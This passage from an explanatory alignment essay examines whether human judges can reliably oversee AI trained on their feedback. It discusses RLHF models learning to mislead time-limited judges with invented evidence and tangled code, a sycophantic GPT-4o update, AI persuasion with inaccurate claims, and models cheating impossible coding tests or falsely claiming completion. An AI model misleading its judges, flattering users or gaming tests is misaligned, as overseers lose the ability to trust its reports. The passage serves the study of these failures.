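Correctness barely improved. With the task-specific reward, the judges' error rate rose to 58.5%, worse than random guessing between two answers. Part of the increase may come from the scoring. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as disagreement, so an unsure verdict on a correct answer was an error. But that can't explain why judges approved more wrong answers.

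The judges put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' output. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code so tangled that judges relied on their own tests, and its programs often passed those while failing many of the official ones. In one case, a wrong program from the trained model passed all the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the judge tried.

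Any training that makes a model better could make its remaining mistakes harder to spot, even if nobody rewards it for fooling a judge. As a control, Wen and colleagues therefore trained the models on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and judges approved far fewer extra wrong outputs than after training on the substitute reward. This suggests that the substitute reward, rather than training in general, led judges to approve more wrong outputs.

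The judges rated single outputs, not pairs, so the study does not measure the comparison assumption directly. If about half the answers were correct, an error rate above 50% means the judges approved wrong answers more often than right ones, so they might also have preferred the wrong answer in a pair. But with a pair, they would have seen arguments for opposite choices, and one argument might have exposed invented evidence in the other, as in a debate.

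### What the replication found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found serious problems in the question-answering task. The code cut the stories to about a tenth of their usual length before passing them to the model. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

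Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward, in which the training reward rose while correctness fell slightly. They then gave the model and the reward model the whole story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its correctness no longer fell.

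This is strong evidence that the original result does not hold for ordinary training in which the system and the reward model have the information they need. It is weaker evidence about human judges, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also tested only one of the three set-ups. In the programming task, the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but in an earlier version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that result.

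The original researchers replied in the same place that they had designed the reward model to be flawed, since people with little time can't check long articles either. This is a reasonable defence for keeping the story from the reward model, but a much weaker one for keeping it from the system. A system that can't find the right answer can improve its score only by sounding better, so the experiment hardly tests whether training leads to correct answers or just better-sounding ones when the system could learn to give either. In the control, though, training on true correctness did improve the answers, which suggests that the model could still learn something useful.

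The programming result is therefore the best evidence from the study. The question-answering result still shows that some wrong arguments mislead people who have the passage in front of them, but it doesn't show that normal training would produce those arguments. The models were small by current standards, and the correct answers came from people who had no time limit. Judges with an hour instead of three minutes might have caught most of the mistakes, as the data-and-effort view would predict. Wen and colleagues recommend testing judges of different ability.

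### The flattering GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had, among other changes, added a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It also believes that user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

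OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

This case shows that judges can share a bias in real use, and that asking more judges of the same kind does not reveal it. The trial users favoured the update partly for qualities that the training signal had rewarded. However, the case does not show that training made users worse at judging. They probably already liked agreeable answers, and training made such answers more common. OpenAI also changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

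Expert testers had noticed something before the release, and within two days of the full release OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. Someone who holds the effort view could say that the company already had better judges and should have trusted them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs up records only a user's first reaction, and a user who enjoys one flattering answer may object to the hundredth.

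### Persuasion and accuracy

A system trained to convince people would tend to become more accurate if people found accurate statements more convincing than inaccurate ones, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that they do not. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders held text conversations with participants, mostly about British policy proposals. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than elite competitive debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes.

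The advantage seems to come from making more claims. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one group to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

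Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' impression that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The participants' task differed from that of a judge in training. Each heard only one side, nobody asked them to find errors or compare two answers, and policy opinions have no correct answer to check against. The researchers had also prompted the AI systems to persuade, not trained them on these participants' reactions. The study therefore shows that people have a weakness that could be exploited in training, but not that this happens.

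Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally persuasive. This is closer to the milder case above, in which the judge's error is independent of quality, than to the one in which it grows as quality falls. Training for persuasion would then not favour claims because they are false, but it would still produce more false claims if they were easier to make than true ones, as they probably are on difficult subjects.

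When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A label collected right after the conversation would have reflected the larger effect. Developers could reduce the problem by limiting how much judges read, as the DeepMind researchers did with their critic.

### An experiment that would decide the question

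None of these studies measures how accurately people compare two behaviours before and after a system has trained on their comparisons. An experiment to measure this would need questions with known answers that judges can't look up, and a system with all the information it needs to answer correctly. One copy of the system would train on judges' comparisons, with judges comparing its new answers throughout training, and another would train on the correct answers. Judges would then compare pairs of answers from the original system and from each trained copy. Each pair would contain one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Separate groups of judges would have three minutes, 30 minutes or three hours per pair.

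Testing three sources of pairs under three time limits would take about 2,900 hours of judging, compared with 150 hours for Wen and colleagues' entire human study. This assumes 270 verdicts per combination, enough to distinguish a judge who is right 55% of the time from one who is right 45% of the time. That would be expensive but possible for a large company.

If judges with three minutes stayed above 50% on pairs from the copy trained on their comparisons, their errors would have stayed random enough for more labels to help. If the three-minute judges fell below 50% but judges with three hours did not, the data-and-effort view would be right about the remedy, though each label would take 60 times as long. If even the three-hour judges fell below 50%, and only on pairs from the copy trained on comparisons, then training would have produced behaviours that mislead careful people, as the fundamental-limit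 view predicts. If accuracy fell equally for both copies, the likely reason would be that better systems make subtler mistakes, whatever they are trained on.

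## Whether judging stays easier than producing

A judge could fall behind even if training never exploited his mistakes, because better systems produce work that is harder to assess. People who expect training by comparison to keep working often reply that judging work is easier than producing it, so a judge can assess work well beyond what he could do himself.

### The claim

Leike and colleagues' 2018 proposal rests on two assumptions, one of which is that for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they mean that it takes less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or is easier in the sense of computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires. This goes further than the observation that people can recognise what they can't demonstrate. Someone who can't make a simulated robot hop may still know exactly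 how it should hop, but the assumption also covers judges who may have no idea how to do the task.

The proposal needs this assumption so that people can train systems to do things they can't do themselves, and can work up from simple tasks to harder ones.

Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible answers, such as yes-or-no questions. Anyone can answer "no" when asked whether a program has a security hole, but judging that answer requires examining the program. They think the assumption holds again if the system must also explain its answer, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. But a judge must also reject bad explanations, which the readers in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment often failed to do.

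Leike later made a broader claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), where he calls it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation and says that it holds for alignment research too. His strategy depended on this, since he wanted to build an AI system that could make more progress on alignment than people can, and somebody would have to judge its research. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gave the example of a bug in a program, which is much easier to confirm once somebody has pointed to the line than to find. He has left open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world, for instance if a judge has to assess code without running it.

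### Problems whose answers are quick to check

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do. The player has to fill a grid so that no row, column or box contains the same number twice. A hard puzzle takes a long time to solve, but checking a completed grid means looking at nine squares in each of nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, or 243 looks in all. A grid with $N$ squares on each side takes $3N^2$ looks, which is 30,000 for a 100 by 100 grid. With every known method, the time needed to solve a grid can grow exponentially with its size.

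In computer science, a problem is in the class NP if every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is also in the class P if a computer can find the answer quickly without being given a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would make their answers quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved this.

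For many tasks, judging is no easier than producing. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and somebody can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but testing it would take years. Preparation can make judging easier. An answer key makes it trivial to check answers to a mathematics problem, and good tests do much the same for a program, though tests have their own faults.

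In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the comparison with NP proves very little, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one that prints "hello" and ends, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

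The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy replied that for a fixed question, checking can't be harder than producing if the judge may choose how to check. The judge can ignore the proof and find the answer the way the producer did. In Wentworth's example, the producer chooses an easy program while the judge has to deal with every program, so they face different problems. Kosoy's argument is correct, but it assumes that the judge can carry out the producer's method, which a person judging a more capable AI system often can't do.

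### A correct fragment that is hard to confirm

Even Sudoku becomes hard to judge if the system shows only part of its solution, as in the example from Arbital. Here are two attempts at a small puzzle with four numbers. The puzzle gives the top row, and the system has added two numbers in the first column.

```
Fragment A       Fragment B

1 2 | 3 4        1 2 | 3 4
. . | . .        . . | . .
----+----        ----+----
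2 . | . .        3 . | . .
3 . | . .        4 . | . .
```

Neither fragment repeats a number in any row, column or box. Fragment A belongs to a complete solution, but fragment B doesn't. The only number missing from B's first column is 2, and it would have to go in the top-left box, which already has a 2.

You can see this in a moment in such a small grid, but in a very large one the contradiction might appear only after thousands of deductions. The puzzle's maker, however, could easily produce correct fragments. He could start from a complete grid, rub out most of the numbers to make the puzzle, and later copy a few of them back.

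Judging fragments is about as hard as solving the whole puzzle. A judge who could always tell whether a fragment belongs to a complete solution could solve an ordinary Sudoku by trying numbers in each empty square until one gave a fragment that can be completed. With 81 squares and nine numbers, this takes at most 729 judgements. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* covers a similar situation for language models, in which a verifier checks whether the beginning of a text can still lead to a text that meets the requirements. Having such a verifier can make an intractable problem tractable.

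In training, developers may want to reward partial work, such as the first half of a proof or a plan for an experiment. A judge who rates such work by where it will lead has to know something about how to finish it.

Judging gets easier if the judge can ask for each fragment to be completed. He can check a completed version of fragment A in 48 looks, and nobody can complete fragment B. If he prefers whichever fragment comes with a valid completion, he will rank the two correctly without having to prove that B can't be completed. But a system then gets no credit for a correct fragment that it can't complete.

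A reader of Wentworth's post gave a similar example from arithmetic. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the product that it has exactly two prime factors. Again, the producer can make the judge's task easy by revealing the primes.

### How reliable a check has to be

Christiano also replied to Wentworth. He thinks everyday experience leads people to believe that checking is easier. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thinks a judge can avoid most of the hard cases. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile instead of getting better measuring equipment. Likewise, he can send back any program if he can't tell whether it stops.

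Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary. If someone is looking for programs that fool the judge, the judge may be sure that a program stops when it doesn't, and so won't send it back. Wentworth also thinks the everyday examples come from tasks where people can miss things without serious consequences. If reviewers faced the death penalty for overlooking an error, hardly anyone would feel competent to review a paper.

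Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write one under those conditions either. He thinks people can delegate work to AI systems as long as a bad piece of work has a meaningful chance of being caught. He accepts that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, mainly because an attacker can concentrate on one weak point while a defender has to cover them all. But once somebody has pointed out a security hole, other people can usually confirm it easily, and AI critics could point out the holes. He asked for examples of holes that are really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at some entries from a contest for writing innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

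Wentworth objected that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them is weak evidence. Christiano suggested looking in areas where people can establish the truth in some other way. For example, if Alice claims that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can still prove it by breaking in. He also suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or 100 hours to confirm, because checking should become gradually harder before it becomes impossible.

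Christiano's answer is convincing for software, where a successful attack proves that the code has a flaw. It helps less with a philosophical argument or a long-term forecast. Another reader pointed out that even software may still have flaws when an AI critic stops finding any.

### Plans that nobody can test first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more pessimistic argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). He imagines people asking an AI system much more capable than they are for a plan to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He argues that the plan is worth having only if the system knows things about the world that people don't, so people can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. He thinks that if they could foresee all its effects, the system would have to be much weaker than people in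 that field. A system that understands its situation could also choose a plan because it will deceive the people checking it.

Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), calls the claim that people couldn't check such work "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says the claim doesn't fit practical experience in research and development, where checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field. He later gave several examples in discussion. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Verifying that quantum mechanics explains what physicists observe is much easier than inventing the theory was, and testing a graphics chip is much easier than building one.

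Most of these examples involve checking something that already exists. The buyer of a chip can run it, and a physicist can compare a theory with experiments. The assumption Leike and colleagues made in 2018 was also about outcomes. Yudkowsky is talking about plans that people have to approve before there is an outcome, and whose failure could be too serious to allow a second try. Both men could therefore be right about their own cases.

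Experience in research may also make individual judges look better than they are. Bowkis and colleagues note that 19th-century physicists widely believed that light waves travel through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Science progressed because later work corrected mistakes of judgement. This happens more reliably in physics than in fields like psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. A training label records what one judge thinks when the work arrives, without years of later results to draw on.

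In the same post, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no fixed way of calculating rewards that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI system to optimise as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about training in which the source of the reward gets smarter along with the system. So the two also disagree about whether AI assistance could improve judges quickly enough.

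### Easier and easy enough

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth returned to the disagreement and guessed that Christiano believes checking is generally "easy" in some sense, a stronger claim than that checking is easier than producing. One reply was that Wentworth had argued against the wrong claim. A person who buys a refrigerator may miss some of its defects, but would find it even harder to design a better one.

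Computer science has a formal example of the same distinction. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compare finding true statements about what a program does with checking statements that someone else has supplied. Finding them is harder, but checking still isn't easy, because a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result about what computers can't decide about programs, applies to both tasks.

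Training by comparison depends more on whether judging is easy enough for the judge than on whether it is easier than producing. Suppose checking always takes a tenth as long as producing. If an AI system does work that would take a person 10,000 hours, checking it takes 1,000 hours, and a judge who has only an afternoon may do no better than chance. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is no easier than adding them, but any patient person can do it.

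A fixed advantage for the judge doesn't last as systems take on larger tasks. The judge needs the effort of judging to grow much more slowly than the effort of producing, as the effort of checking a Sudoku does compared with solving it when the grids get bigger. This is the best reason to make systems show their reasoning or supply a complete solution instead of a fragment.

### Finding a flaw, finding none, and ranking

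Much of this dispute mixes up three tasks. A judge might have to find a flaw in a behaviour, confirm that it has none, or decide which of two flawed behaviours is better.

A judge can show that a program has a flaw by finding one input that makes it fail, but confirming that it has no flaw means accounting for every possible input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Random testing is much quicker but proves less. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the judge can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, but an attacker who can choose the input could deliberately use one that fails.

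Ranking two flawed programs can be relatively easy. Suppose program A fails on 10% of inputs and program B on 30%. If the judge tries each on 50 random inputs and prefers the one with fewer failures, he will choose correctly about 99% of the time. He doesn't have to know what causes the failures or whether he has seen every kind.

Training by comparison requires only ranking. Wentworth's strongest examples, such as software that must be secure against every attack, are about confirming that there are no flaws, so they don't show that comparison fails. But ranking can depend on the other two tasks.

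It depends on finding flaws when the flaw is the main difference between the two behaviours. Suppose one of two programs has a serious security hole and the other has none. The judge finds the hole with probability $f$, in which case he picks the other program. If he misses it, he goes by appearances and picks the flawed program with probability $g$. He is wrong only if he misses the hole and then picks the flawed program, so

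$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - g(1 - f)$$

| How often he picks the flawed program after missing the hole | Accuracy if he finds 10% of holes | Share of holes he must find to beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | any above zero |
| 60% | 46% | more than 17% |
| 80% | 28% | more than 38% |
| 100% | 10% | more than 50% |

The first row supports Christiano's view that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough. If the flawed program looks no better than the other, a judge who misses nine out of ten security holes can still provide useful labels. But leaving out security checks can make a program shorter and easier to read, so a judge who misses the hole might pick the flawed program 80% of the time. He would then have to find almost four in ten holes to beat chance.

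In this example, the judge never has to confirm that the better program has no flaws. He comes closer to needing this when both programs have flaws and the worse flaw is harder to see. Suppose program A has a minor flaw that he finds 90% of the time, and program B has a serious one that he finds 10% of the time. He prefers A if he finds B's flaw, prefers B if he finds only A's, and guesses if he finds neither. He will be right only 14.5% of the time, because he usually sees A's flaw and thinks B has none. To do better, he has to consider how likely it is that B has a serious flaw he missed.

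Deciding whether to use the program also requires more than a ranking. A bank that knows only that A is more secure than B doesn't know whether either is secure enough.

Conversely, a way of checking behaviours doesn't always provide a way of ranking them. Wei treats ease of ranking as a separate condition for training, in addition to quick and reliable checks. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake eleven years later. Most of Kempe's argument was still valuable, since it shows that five colours are enough. In 2005, Georges Gonthier produced a proof of the four-colour theorem that a computer could check in full. A program that checks such proofs would reject both a formal version of Kempe's proof and a page of nonsense without ranking them, whereas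 a mathematician could easily say which was better.

Formal proofs make it easy to confirm that the reasoning contains no mistakes, which is what people find hardest with long informal arguments. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. For other kinds of work, Wei notes that developers can average pass-or-fail results over many examples to get a graded score. This score can rank two systems, but it doesn't show which of two failed attempts at the same problem came closer.

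### Evidence from recent AI systems

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. For example, people can easily tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they find it hard to define exactly what makes something look like one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is also systematically wrong.

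Bowkis and colleagues list mistakes that AI systems already make in complex work, including convincing but false mathematical proofs and exaggerated claims about unfinished research. On programming tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are relatively easy to catch now, but could become harder to catch as developers give AI systems tasks that are harder to check.

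Results like these come from cases where somebody knows the truth in advance. For example, if a task is impossible, any claim to have completed it is false, so nobody has to inspect the work. Researchers can't measure mistakes in a plan for long-term safety research this way, so the available figures are probably a better guide to tasks people can judge than to tasks they can't.

A researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, reports in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AI systems seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual work and writing. This is one person's impression, and he suspects several causes. But it fits what Wei calls the verifier's law, that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If people could judge conceptual work as reliably as tests check code, training should have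 improved it more.

There is also evidence that a judge can assess work he couldn't have produced. In a study by Elasky and colleagues, a critic's help made Gemini 3 Flash better at judging answers to visual puzzles that it could rarely solve itself. Unlike much safety research, though, those puzzles have solutions that a program can check.

Leike has been cautious about how much success so far proves. He said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman yet. A more direct test of his principle would be to have experts judge answers to problems they had tried and failed to solve, and measure how their accuracy changes as the problems get harder.
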